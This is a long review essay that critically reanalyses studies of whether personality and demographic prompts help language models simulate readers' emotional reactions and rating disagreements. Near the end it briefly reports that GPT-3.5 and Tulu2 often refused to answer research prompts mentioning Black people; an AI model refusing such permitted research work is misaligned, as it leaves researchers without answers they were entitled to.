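This correlation is based on six groups. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and would be wider if it accounted for the number of traits and reactions the researchers could have compared. The most open group, which has the highest rate, consists of three people. Its rate of 88 per cent cannot be a simple share of events, because these readers reacted neutrally to only 16 per cent of positive and 14 per cent of negative events in the news texts. It may be a sum of several percentages. Correlating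 openness with each of the 36 readers' rates would have been a better test.

Yang and colleagues also claim to find "anxious empathy" in four readers who scored high on both agreeableness and neuroticism. These readers reacted negatively to 52 per cent of the 128 social media posts that left most readers neutral, compared with 34 per cent for eleven agreeable but calm readers and 28 per cent for six anxious but less agreeable ones. This fits the film experiment, in which both traits were associated with more fear and sadness, but four people are too few to confirm the claim.

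Some of Yang and colleagues' explanations do not fit the personality scores. They attribute two groups' persistent negative reactions to low conscientiousness and low extraversion, but one of those groups has the second-highest conscientiousness of the six and the other has the second-highest extraversion. They also suggest that high neuroticism leads readers towards the same emotion, because the least neurotic group had the smallest agreement gap. But that group was also the largest, and the group with the biggest gap was not especially neurotic.

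The comparison between writers and readers does not depend on personality groups, but it has other problems. Yang and colleagues did not have the writers' own ratings, so they used a small emotion classifier to estimate what emotion each text expressed. In 43 per cent of the everyday stories that the classifier labelled negative, most readers felt joy or surprise. The researchers attribute this to a psychological defence against distress. But about two-thirds of these stories come from a website where people share embarrassing experiences, so readers may have found them funny. The researchers also counted all surprise as positive, including surprise at bad news.

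### Predicting the readers' labels

For the main test of the models, Yang and colleagues selected 413 events that seemed to divide the six personality groups. The groups had to favour different emotions, and the members of each group had to agree reasonably well with one another, with a consensus score above 0.3. Personality information should be most useful on these events, because a model that gives everybody the same answer must be wrong about some groups.

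The selection is less strict than it sounds. If three readers choose three different emotions, their consensus score is:

1 − log 3 / log 7 ≈ 0.44

The group of three therefore passes on every event, even when its members do not agree at all. Small groups also favour different emotions by chance. With the probabilities used for the chance column above, three readers would favour an emotion other than the most common one about 41 per cent of the time. Some of the 413 events probably reflect this chance variation, which no personality description could help a model predict.

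Each model named the two most likely emotions in order. The general prompt asked for an average person's reaction. The trait prompt gave a person's Big Five scores and told the model to imagine being that person. The third prompt added an instruction to think step by step. The table shows how often the model's first choice was right and how often either of its two choices was right.

| Model | First choice: general | Traits | Traits and reasoning | Either choice: general | Traits | Traits and reasoning |
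|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 27% | 31% | 49% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 25% | 23% | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 28% | 25% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 28% | 26% | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 22% | 20% | 22% | 43% | 38% | 39% |

One random guess would be right 14 per cent of the time, and two guesses would include the right answer 29 per cent of the time. The models did better than chance, but the trait prompt made no consistent difference. Averaged over the five models, it raised accuracy by 1 percentage point when only the first choice counted and by 2 points when either of two choices could be correct.

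GPT-5.1's results seem to come from only 100 of the 413 events. Its percentages exactly match whole numbers of correct answers on 44 news items, 22 social media posts and 34 everyday stories. With the general prompt, for example, it was right on 14, 4 and 11 of them, or 29 in total. Yang and colleagues do not mention this sample when they describe the subset. If GPT-5.1 was tested on 100 events, each of its figures has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, which is larger than any difference between its prompts.

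The best evidence that trait descriptions help GPT-5.1 is the rise from 49 to 56 per cent when either choice counts. Because the prompts used the same events, the statistical significance of this rise depends on how many answers changed. If the trait prompt corrected eight answers and spoiled one, the gain would be significant, but if it corrected nine and spoiled two, it would not. The researchers report only the totals, so we can't tell whether the gain is significant.

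Even if the gain is reliable, it might not come from the personality scores. Unlike the general prompt, the trait prompt also told the model to decide whether the reaction was positive, negative or neutral before naming an emotion, and listed the emotions in each category. A fair comparison would include this step in both prompts. It is also unclear whether the models had to match one reader's label or the most common label in that reader's group, which would be easier to predict.

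Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 100 events drawn at random from the whole dataset. Its first choice was right 35 per cent of the time with the general prompt, 36 per cent with traits and 35 per cent with traits and reasoning. When either of its two choices could count as correct, accuracy fell slightly across the same prompts, from 56 per cent to 54 and then 52. Always giving the most common label among all 36 readers for each event would match about half of the readers. GPT-5.1 would need to predict the typical reaction much better before differences between readers became the main obstacle.

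The paper's abstract nevertheless states that personality information "significantly improves comprehension". The results don't support this claim for predicting reactions, but they don't rule out a modest benefit either, since a sample of 100 events could easily miss a five-point improvement. Yang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the spread of the models' answers is unknown.

### Social media and smaller models

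All five models scored low on the social media posts in the difficult subset. GPT-5.1's first choice was right 18 per cent of the time with the general and trait prompts and 27 per cent with added reasoning. Llama 3 8B scored between 5 and 14 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that models understand informal online exchanges poorly because they learn mainly from well-structured texts.

However, there were only 22 posts, so 18 per cent is four correct answers and 27 per cent is six. With the general prompt, GPT-5.1 did slightly better in the random sample on social media (37 per cent of 35 posts) than on news (34 per cent) or everyday life (33 per cent). It may do worse on the most divisive posts, but there is no sign that it does worse on social media in general.

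The researchers also conclude that detailed prompts help large models and confuse small ones. The only large model tested was GPT-5.1, whose first-choice accuracy moved by two points in either direction. Qwen3 8B, one of the smallest models, improved the most with traits, by eight points, while Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B got slightly worse. These differences are too small and irregular to show an effect of size, and results from four small models are weak evidence of what current leading models can do.

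### Plausible explanations of a feeling

The results that most favour personality information come from a different task. Yang and colleagues gave each model an event *and* the emotion a reader had reported, and asked it to explain why the reader felt that way. The model wrote one explanation from the text alone, one with the reader's MBTI type and one with the reader's Big Five scores. Five trained reviewers then chose the best of the three on each of three criteria:

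- consistency: whether the explanation suits the reader's personality
- plausibility: whether the steps from event to emotion make sense
- specificity: whether it explains this emotion and not just any emotion

If the reviewers had no preference, each kind of explanation would win a third of the time. The table gives the range over the five models.

| Criterion | Text alone | MBTI type | Big Five scores |
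|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5–15% | 16–20% | 68–79% |
| Plausibility | 14–22% | 15–23% | 55–70% |
| Specificity | 18–24% | 12–19% | 57–69% |

The reviewers' preference is much too large to be chance, but the prompts made it almost certain on consistency, because the model that saw only the text had no personality to be consistent with. The Big Five prompt defined all five traits and required the model to name the ones that mattered most, while the MBTI prompt supplied four letters and asked for a brief analysis. Reviewers may have preferred the fuller, more explicit explanation regardless of which personality test is better.

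None of this required the model to predict anything. Suppose a reader with high neuroticism and high conscientiousness reports fear after reading that an aircraft has vanished from radar. The model can explain that anxious people dwell on danger. If the same reader had reported feeling neutral, it could have explained that disciplined people control their emotions. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a model that can produce either one may be unable to predict which emotion the reader would report.

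The reviewers couldn't check whether the explanations were true, because nobody had asked the readers why they felt as they did. Yang and colleagues told the reviewers to mark down explanations that merely work backwards from the given emotion, but every model had to start from that emotion. Giving the models a false emotion in some cases would be more informative. If reviewers rated those explanations just as highly, their approval would not be evidence that a model understands the reader.

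People's approval can also be misleading when they judge labels instead of explanations. Su and colleagues cite research in which asking people to approve a model's suggested labels changed the distribution of subjective labels. A simulation therefore needs to be compared with reactions that people reported before they saw any model's answer.

GPT-5.1's explanations based on Big Five scores won 70 per cent of the plausibility comparisons, the highest share of any model. But when given Big Five scores for the difficult events, it predicted the correct emotion only 27 per cent of the time, slightly less often than without them.

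### Big Five or MBTI prompts

Yang and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores work better than MBTI types and reduce the "personality illusion", in which a model imitates the manner of a personality without reacting as such a person would. But they used MBTI types only in the explanation task and never had a model predict a reader's emotion from one, so their experiment does not show which kind of description makes simulated readers more accurate.

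There are still good reasons to expect the Big Five to do better than MBTI. Nine of the 36 readers have the type ISTJ, and their neuroticism scores range from 0.19 to 0.84, nearly the full range among all 36. An MBTI prompt would describe all nine identically, although neuroticism is the trait with the best-established links to negative emotion.

Researchers still use the MBTI largely because it is convenient. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) acknowledges criticism of its reliability and validity but prefers it to the Big Five because it is easier to use and evaluate.

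With Persona-E², a researcher could directly compare the effects of different personality descriptions. The researcher could give a model each reader's Big Five scores, then that reader's MBTI type, then another reader's scores, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and check the model's answers against all 3,111 of the original reader's labels. Using that many labels would greatly reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of events. The result would still apply only to 36 students from one country, and testing whether it holds for anyone else would require a larger sample of people.

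## Big Five prompts and the appraisal of everyday situations: the CoRE benchmark

Yang and colleagues' results do not settle whether trait prompts make a model's answers more varied. *Too Categorical to be Human* (October 2026 version) introduces CoRE, a benchmark that can help answer this question. The researchers gave eight models ten personality descriptions and measured how widely the answers varied and how close they came to people's answers.

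CoRE tests appraisals, with the emotion named in advance. It also measures variation between situations, whereas flattening concerns variation between readers, and a model could in principle reproduce one kind of variation correctly but not the other.

### Situations, questions and participants

The benchmark has 270 short scenarios for 15 emotions, with 14 to 25 per emotion. One happiness scenario is about eating a favourite food. The researchers started from situations that people described in Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study and used GPT-4o to write more. Two people then checked each scenario, and members of the team edited those that remained.

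Participants imagined they had recently been in the situation and felt the named emotion. They then answered 17 questions from the 1985 study on eleven-point scales, including how much effort the situation required, how responsible they felt for it and how cheated they felt.

The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States, who rated 30 scenarios each. After excluding those who failed attention checks or skipped too much, they had 41 participants and an average of 3.7 ratings per scenario. They do not report the participants' personalities. Each model answered every question about every scenario once, for a total of 4,590 answers per model.

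### Emotions as clouds of points

The 17 ratings of a scenario can serve as the coordinates of a point, so the 18 guilt scenarios form a cloud of 18 points for each model. For people, each point is the average of the ratings from everyone who rated that scenario.

To measure how far apart two clouds are, the researchers use a version of the Wasserstein distance. For clouds of equal size, it pairs each point in one cloud with a point in the other:

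W₂ = √(average squared distance between paired points), using the pairing that gives the smallest result

Suppose there were only one question, about pleasantness, and a model rated four anger scenarios 2, 3, 4 and 5 and four hope scenarios 7, 8, 9 and 10. The best pairing matches each anger scenario with a hope scenario 5 points away, so the distance between the emotions is 5. The distance within anger is the average distance between random halves of its four scenarios. The halves are 2 apart if one contains 2 and 3, and 1 apart for either of the other splits, so the average is 1.33. Dividing 5 by 1.33 gives a separation ratio of 3.75. A high ratio means that emotions are distinct and that the model rates the situations within each one similarly.

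CoRE averages the distance between emotions over all 105 pairs, and the distance within emotions over 30 random splits of each cloud. Before calculating these distances, the researchers rescale the answers to each question so that their total variance is the same for people and for every model. As in the earlier example with ten readers, the total consists of variance between groups and variance within them. A model with tight clouds will therefore usually also have clouds that are far apart, so the two findings are not independent.

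### Emotions in models and in people

The table gives the distances and two further results, which the text below explains. The models are in order of their separation ratio.

| | Between emotions | Within emotions | Ratio | Ratio with noise added | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – | 0.26 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
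| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.72 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

Every model's ratings differ more between emotions than people's do, and vary less within each emotion. The three newest models have the highest ratios of between-emotion to within-emotion variation, so there is no sign that progress in general ability is solving the problem.

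The classifier score shows how well a simple statistical model can tell from the 17 ratings which emotion a scenario was meant to evoke. It runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.07. With human ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47 per cent of the shame scenarios for guilt. With the models' ratings, these error rates were only 17 and 23 per cent, respectively. People evidently experience many situations that evoke shame much as they experience those that evoke guilt, while models give each emotion a more distinctive pattern of ratings.

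The broad arrangement is still similar. Pleasantness separates the emotions most strongly for both people and models. The next strongest separator is effort for people and responsibility for models.

Models' descriptions of how they rate emotions also match their actual ratings more closely than people's do. The researchers asked which questions best distinguish two emotions, then checked which ones did so in the ratings. The average correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55 for the models and 0.06 for people. This consistency may make a simulated reader less like a real one.

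### How much of the difference is noise

Each scenario has so few ratings that its human average depends heavily on who rated it. The reliability of these averages is 0.44, so differences between raters cause more than half of the variation among the averages. This noise spreads out the human clouds and blurs the boundaries between emotions.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they recalculated the human ratio with one to five raters per scenario and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.39, still far below any model's. Second, they added random noise to the models' ratings, equal in size to the estimated error in the human averages. This lowered the models' ratios to between 1.51 and 1.80.

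Noise appears to matter much more under the second method. The average gap to the human ratio across the eight models falls from 0.95 to 0.38, a drop of about 60 per cent. This method seems better because it does not extrapolate to panels much larger than the real ones. The remaining difference is statistically reliable for the distance between emotions in every model and for the distance within them in every model except QwQ 32B. The classifier result changes less, with 73 per cent of the average gap remaining.

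Noise also affects the comparison of models with one another. For the same emotion, the clouds of two models were 2.37 apart on average, while those of two random groups of participants were 4.14 apart. Adding noise raised the distance between models to 3.76. The human groups also covered fewer scenarios, and in a separate test, reducing the models' clouds to the same size raised the distance from 2.37 to 2.77. The models remained closer together than the human groups in both tests, but the researchers do not report applying both corrections at once, which might remove most of the difference.

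### Leaving out the name of the emotion

Naming the emotion keeps disagreement about what a person would feel from affecting the appraisals. But it also means the model doesn't have to infer the emotion, which a simulated reader must do. If a model is told that it felt guilty, its appraisals might describe typical guilt and depend little on the situation.

The researchers therefore repeated the test on the models without the name. The ratios fell for all eight, to between 1.47 and 2.01, but stayed above the human ratio of about 1.3. Another language model matched each model's descriptions of its feelings to one of the 15 emotions. On average, it matched them to the intended emotion only 53 per cent of the time. It matched none of the descriptions to contempt, and many of those meant for other emotions to frustration.

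The difference also remained when only scenarios that a model had interpreted as intended were included. The models' ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same scenarios. But people always saw the name of the emotion. Without it, their ratings might have varied even more, and they might often have missed the intended emotion.

### When the pattern appears in training

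To find out where the pattern comes from, the researchers tested six versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Mid-training continues this on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of more carefully selected data. The developers then train the model on long texts, and finally tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

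An early version may continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers took its rating to be whichever of the scale's eleven points it assigned the highest probability.

After pre-training, the model separated the emotions less than people do. Separation increased most after mid-training. Later tuning hardly changed it, but did make the model put more of its probability on a single rating. This suggests that the sharp boundaries between emotions do not come from the training that turns a model into a polite assistant.

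However, the mid-training data already includes much material from such assistants. At least 7 per cent is synthetic reasoning, including traces from QwQ and Gemini models, and about another 6 per cent is synthetic instruction data. The model could have learned sharp distinctions between emotions from this material. Testing this would require a version trained without it.

The model's ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did at every stage, even after pre-training. The researchers suggest that learning to predict text from the internet makes a model's idea of each emotion uniform. A simpler possibility is that the earliest version hardly understood the questions and gave nearly the same ratings to everything. Its ratings would then differ little within or between emotions, as was the case. Results from one small model can't show which explanation is right.

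### Ten personality prompts

The personality descriptions come from *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a study in which models with different personas argued about moral dilemmas. Each Big Five trait has two descriptions, one for a high level of the trait and one for a low level, and both are extreme. The low-agreeableness prompt describes "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy". The high-neuroticism prompt describes someone constantly on edge who struggles to contain their anger and often feels overwhelmed by depression. People with low agreeableness scores are rarely so unpleasant, and most people score closer to the middle.

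For each prompt, the researchers compared a model's ratings with the ones it gave without a personality, across all 255 combinations of emotion and question. The table shows the share of combinations whose ratings changed significantly, averaged over the eight models. It also shows how the prompt changed the distance from the human ratings and the agreement with appraisal theory. Without a personality, the distance was 3.45 and the agreement was 0.69. Agreement is the correlation with the links between appraisals and emotions found in a large meta-analysis of human studies.

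| Prompt | Ratings changed | Distance from people | Agreement with theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | 47% | +0.44 | +0.01 |
| Low neuroticism | 49% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| High agreeableness | 15% | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Low agreeableness | 53% | +0.81 | −0.18 |
| High conscientiousness | 17% | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Low conscientiousness | 52% | +0.47 | −0.08 |
| High openness | 4% | +0.09 | +0.01 |
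| Low openness | 47% | +0.41 | −0.06 |
| High extraversion | 20% | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Low extraversion | 26% | −0.07 | −0.01 |

Neuroticism had the strongest effect overall, followed by agreeableness and conscientiousness, which were nearly equal, then openness and extraversion. With the high-neuroticism prompt, all eight models judged that situations required more effort, and the direction of that change is at least plausible.

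For the other traits, the low version of the prompt changed the model's answers more than the high version did. Telling a model that it is open to experience made almost no difference, perhaps because it already answers like an open, agreeable and conscientious person. The wording may also contribute, since the low-openness prompt is much longer than the high one and adds that the person is timid, lacks intellect and avoids attention, which goes well beyond low openness.

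The low prompts generally made models report paying less attention to the situation and needing less effort to deal with it. Answers changed most for situations that involved challenge, anger or frustration, and least for those that involved disgust. GPT-5.6 Luna was the least affected model. Only two of the ten prompts changed its answers to more than half of the 17 questions, compared with nine for both DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B.

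### More variety, further from people

The personality prompts lowered every model's separation ratio, mainly by widening the spread within each emotion. The prompts that lowered it most also tended to move the ratings away from those of the human participants and from what appraisal theory predicts, so a lower ratio is not enough to show that a model's ratings have become more human.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people rate the effort required by four situations, and a model rates them with and without a prompt that describes a careless person:

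| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7.0 | 1.58 | – |
| Model without a personality | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Model with the careless personality | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.58 | 4.0 |

With the prompt, the model's ratings have the same standard deviation as people's, but they are four points lower on average, and the model now rates the situation that people find hardest as the easiest. Matching standard deviations therefore don't show that the model gave high ratings to the same situations as people did.

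In CoRE, the personality prompts increased the distance from the human ratings in 81 per cent of the 80 combinations of model and prompt. The average increase was 0.25, or about 7 per cent, but the low-agreeableness prompt increased the distance by 23 per cent. No single prompt had a statistically significant effect after correction for testing ten prompts, but eight models were too few for any prompt to reach significance. Even if all eight moved in the same direction, the corrected p-value would be 10 × 2 / 2⁸, or 0.078, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The smallest corrected p-value the researchers report is 0.078, so at least one prompt moved all eight models in the same direction.

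A very disagreeable person should answer differently from most people, so greater distance from the average participant is not necessarily a mistake. Since the researchers did not compare the prompted models with people who have those traits, we can't tell whether the models moved too far, too little or in the wrong direction. For most prompts, the models' agreement with theory hardly changed. Where it did weaken, the result is more worrying, because even disagreeable people presumably associate anger with unfairness.

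*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of simulated populations, provides better evidence of overshoot. It compared eight models with people on three tasks. Some models gave similar answers for many personas, some covered only a small part of the human range, and others varied widely but outside that range. The models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated differences between traits far beyond those found in people. Adding personas did not help, and larger models in the Qwen3 family exaggerated more than smaller ones.

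### Nationality prompts

The CoRE researchers also told the models that they were from and lived in the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan. These prompts left the separation between emotions almost unchanged. For every model, the ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those given when the prompt did not specify a nationality.

The personality prompts may have had more effect because they describe feelings and behaviour. A model can easily predict that someone described as always on edge will find a situation tiring. A country's name describes neither, so the model would have to have learned how people there tend to appraise events. CoRE can't show how large the differences between countries should have been, since all its participants lived in the United States.

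*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares models given cultural personas with people from different cultures. The models used fewer points of a six-point scale than people did. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with human ratings (0.47).

### Disagreement about the same situation

The CoRE researchers averaged the participants' ratings of each scenario, which removed most of the disagreement between people, but much of this disagreement was systematic. They calculated how each participant's ratings differed from other people's on each half of the scenarios, and the same person's patterns on the two halves correlated at 0.66. Some people may habitually see situations as more effortful or more unfair than others do.

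Two other studies tested whether descriptions of people help models reproduce such disagreement. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) used descriptions of events, each with appraisal ratings from five people. Sun and colleagues used 500 of their personal stories, each also rated by five observers. In both studies, the observers judged how the person in the text had appraised the event, so the results do not directly concern the observers' own feelings.

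The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and the human ratings of the same text, where lower is better. The profiles combined Big Five traits with demographic details. In the last column, the models received people's written reasoning about the event instead of a profile.

| Texts | Model | No profile | Profile | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.96 | – |
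| Event descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 1.09 | – |
| Personal stories | Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Personal stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Personal stories | PsyLLM | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Personal stories | EmoLlama | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Profiles helped both Qwen models, but made Llama and PsyLLM (a model trained on counselling conversations) worse on the personal stories. On the event descriptions, the researchers also tried traits without demographic details, which reduced the distance to 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B and increased it to 1.12 for Llama. The abstract nevertheless calls personality traits and demographic information "critical for measuring subjectivity". All of these models are small, and larger ones may use the profiles better.

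Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers varied most on the questions that divided people most. When given profiles, the models identified the most divisive of the 22 questions for 3 to 8 per cent of the stories, compared with 4.5 per cent expected from guessing. Even a good model would find this hard with only five observers per story.

The written reasoning brought every model closer to the human ratings, although it barely helped EmoLlama. This reasoning describes how a person interpreted the specific event, such as who was to blame or whether anything could be done. A trait profile does not include this information, and researchers who want to simulate people's reactions to a new text will not have their reasoning about it.

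## Differences between groups of readers: offensive text and news headlines

Most datasets that record who gave each rating are about offensive text, so that is where researchers can best test whether models reproduce differences between groups. But judging a text toxic is related to feeling hurt by it, not the same thing. A moderator who has read a thousand similar posts may label a slur hateful and feel nothing. A widow may be hurt by a joke about funerals that she would never call toxic. Asking how offensive a post seems "to you" comes closer to measuring a reaction than asking whether it is hate speech. A model that reproduces group differences in such judgements might still miss the differences in feeling.

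### How much a reader's characteristics explain

The ten datasets that Hu and Collier analysed in 2024 indicate roughly how large the differences between groups are. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings the known facts about the raters explain on their own, and how much they explain together with the text.

| Quality rated | Dataset | Facts about raters | Facts and text |
|---|---|---|---|
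| Toxicity | Kumar | 10.6% | 34.9% |
| Social acceptability | Social-Chem-101 | 9.7% | 43.2% |
| Irony | EPIC | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Toxicity | Annotators with Attitudes | 4.5% | 61.1% |
| Sentiment | Diaz | 3.6% | 32.9% |
| Social bias | SBIC | 3.1% | 75.8% |
| Offensiveness | POPQUORN | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| Toxicity | NLPositionality | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Politeness | POPQUORN | 1.4% | 45.4% |
| Social acceptability | NLPositionality | 0.5% | 51.3% |

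Hu and Collier give the range as 1.4 to 10.6 per cent, which leaves out the last row. None of the datasets recorded personality, which Hu and Collier suggest may account for some of the unexplained variance.

They then tested six models from 2023 on 600 ratings from each of four datasets, with and without a description of the rater. Averaged over the models, the description reduced the error by 0.14 and 0.22 points on two toxicity datasets and by 0.05 on politeness, and slightly improved the detection of irony. But GPT-4, the most accurate model, did slightly worse with a description on both toxicity datasets. The largest gain was for Llama-2-70b, whose error on one of the toxicity datasets fell from 1.70 to 0.91. As with iNews, much of the average gain may come from correcting models whose ratings were generally too high or too low without the description.

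The descriptions helped most with texts on which raters disagreed often but only slightly. A model can apparently change a prediction from 3 to 4 to suit the reader. When readers are split between 0 and 4, it would have to move its prediction across the whole scale, and it rarely does so for the right person.

The much more optimistic figure of 81 per cent from the same paper comes from the American election survey, where personal facts predict many of the answers well, and not from reactions to texts. The abstract's phrase "annotation variance" makes this easy to miss.

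Other work from that time was also inconclusive. Beck, Schuff and colleagues, in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, noted that researchers already disagreed about whether demographic prompts work. Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, got mixed results when they described a person explicitly. Models generally failed to reproduce known human biases when only a name hinted at the person's background.

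### More varied than what?

*Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. The study used 1,000 short descriptions from Persona Hub, a huge collection that language models generated from web pages. A typical entry describes a retired woman in Auckland who holds Sunday barbecues, but the researchers also found one describing a Brazilian spider. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, labelled each of 571 posts as toxic or not, once with each description and 1,000 times without any.

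The researchers scored each run by how well it matched the majority label of six human annotators. Scores varied much more among runs that used personality descriptions than among runs that didn't. When they repeated the runs for selected personas, each persona's score barely changed, so the variation was not random.

However, this compares the model with itself. Without descriptions, the 1,000 runs differ only through random sampling, which is a very low standard for variety. The measure also cannot show whether a persona disagrees with the majority as some real people do or just makes the model less accurate. With the typical persona, Mistral matched the human majority less well than it did without one.

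Fröhling and colleagues tested whether the variation resembles human variation by adding "black" or "conservative" to otherwise neutral descriptions. Sap and colleagues had earlier found that conservative annotators rate posts in African-American English as more toxic, and anti-Black posts as less toxic, than others do. They also found that Black annotators rate anti-Black posts as more toxic than White annotators do. Qwen's average ratings of anti-Black posts followed the expected order, with 4.69 on a five-point scale for Black personas and 4.61 for conservative ones. Mistral's averages were in the reverse order, with 4.51 for Black personas and 4.58 for conservative ones. Both models rated posts in African-American English as slightly more toxic with conservative personas, by 0.04 and 0.09 points.

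Only Qwen's shifts on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. Ratings of these posts were already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger difference. Some individual posts showed much larger differences than the averages. Qwen rated a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones. This suggests the model has learned something about who uses the word and how, although the researchers chose this post because the difference was so large.

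In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) compared variation among personas with variation among people. They used Llama2-13B, a model from 2023, to imitate the annotators of two datasets. In HS-Brexit, three Muslim or immigrant annotators and three researchers with a Western background labelled 1,120 tweets. In ConvAbuse, eight experts in gender studies labelled abuse in about 4,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. In each range, the lower figure is for a temperature of 0.8 and the higher for 0.

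| | People | Personas of individuals | Personas of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 0.35 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.55–0.75 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.65 | 0.60–0.91 | 0.62–0.93 |

The simulated annotators agreed with each other too much, except on ConvAbuse at the highest temperature, where random variation brought their agreement slightly below the human level. Even the disagreement that remained seems not to have been tied to particular personas, which showed few consistent habits when Sarumi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the labels. People did have consistent habits that a classifier could learn, so telling it who the annotator was raised its score on the human HS-Brexit labels from 68.6 to 77.6 out of 100. On the labels from individual personas, the same information lowered the score from 72.2 to 69.4.

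The personas also matched the wrong annotators. A male Muslim migrant persona came closest to two annotators from the Western group, and seven of the eight ConvAbuse annotators resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia.

The HS-Brexit result has a serious weakness. In the sample prompt, the model is asked whether a statement expresses hate "towards Brexit", while the human annotators judged hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. By the prompt's wording, a tweet that praises Brexit and abuses migrants should count as not hateful. ConvAbuse is therefore more reliable evidence of flattening.

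### Personality types and hate speech

Yuan, Nie and colleagues, in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, concluded the opposite, that models exaggerate the differences between readers. They used MBTI personality types instead of demographic groups. They first asked 293 students and university staff to judge whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, and then to state their type. ESFPs called 67.5 per cent of the tweets hate speech, the highest share, and four other types with the letter F (for "feeling") exceeded 60 per cent. ISTJ, ESTP and ESFJ were below 50 per cent.

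Yuan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contrast between feeling and thinking, though ESFJ is also a feeling type. Much of the variation between types may be due to chance, since there were only 18 people per type on average. If people's shares had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the highest and lowest averages among sixteen groups of 18 would typically differ by about 17 points even if personality made no difference.

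Four models with seven or eight billion parameters then labelled three datasets, with each of the sixteen types described in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B exaggerated the differences between types most clearly. On about 20,600 tweets from the dataset that had supplied the survey's 20, its ESFP and ENFP personas disagreed 63 per cent of the time. The ESFP persona favoured "yes" for every tweet, so the ENFP persona must have answered "yes" for only about 37 per cent. In the survey, people of both types answered "yes" more than 60 per cent of the time. The survey tweets were specially selected, but this is unlikely to explain why the gap was only a few points between people and about 63 between the personas.

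The difference between personas was also in the wrong direction. In all four models, thinking personas leaned more towards "yes" than feeling personas did, while in the survey feeling types tended to label more tweets as hate speech. The models may associate "analytical" with applying rules strictly and "warm" with leniency, whereas warm people may be quicker to see the harm in an insult.

Yuan and colleagues also plotted the sixteen types by how similarly they labelled tweets. The human types cluster fairly tightly, and Qwen's are widely scattered. This is weaker evidence because each human point averages several people, which pulls the points together, while each Qwen point comes from a single persona.

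### Naming a race or sex

Two studies tested prompts that name a demographic group. Both used ratings from POPQUORN, in which a broadly representative sample of Americans rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, questions such as how offensive "a White person" would think a text is. These prompts ask about a typical group member instead of having the model answer as one. The study compared each answer with the group's average rating.

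Naming the group in the prompt did not consistently improve predictions. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black participants found the comments, but had no effect on GPT-4's. It made both models worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings. Some models, especially GPT-3.5 and Tulu2, often refused to answer, particularly when the prompt mentioned Black people.

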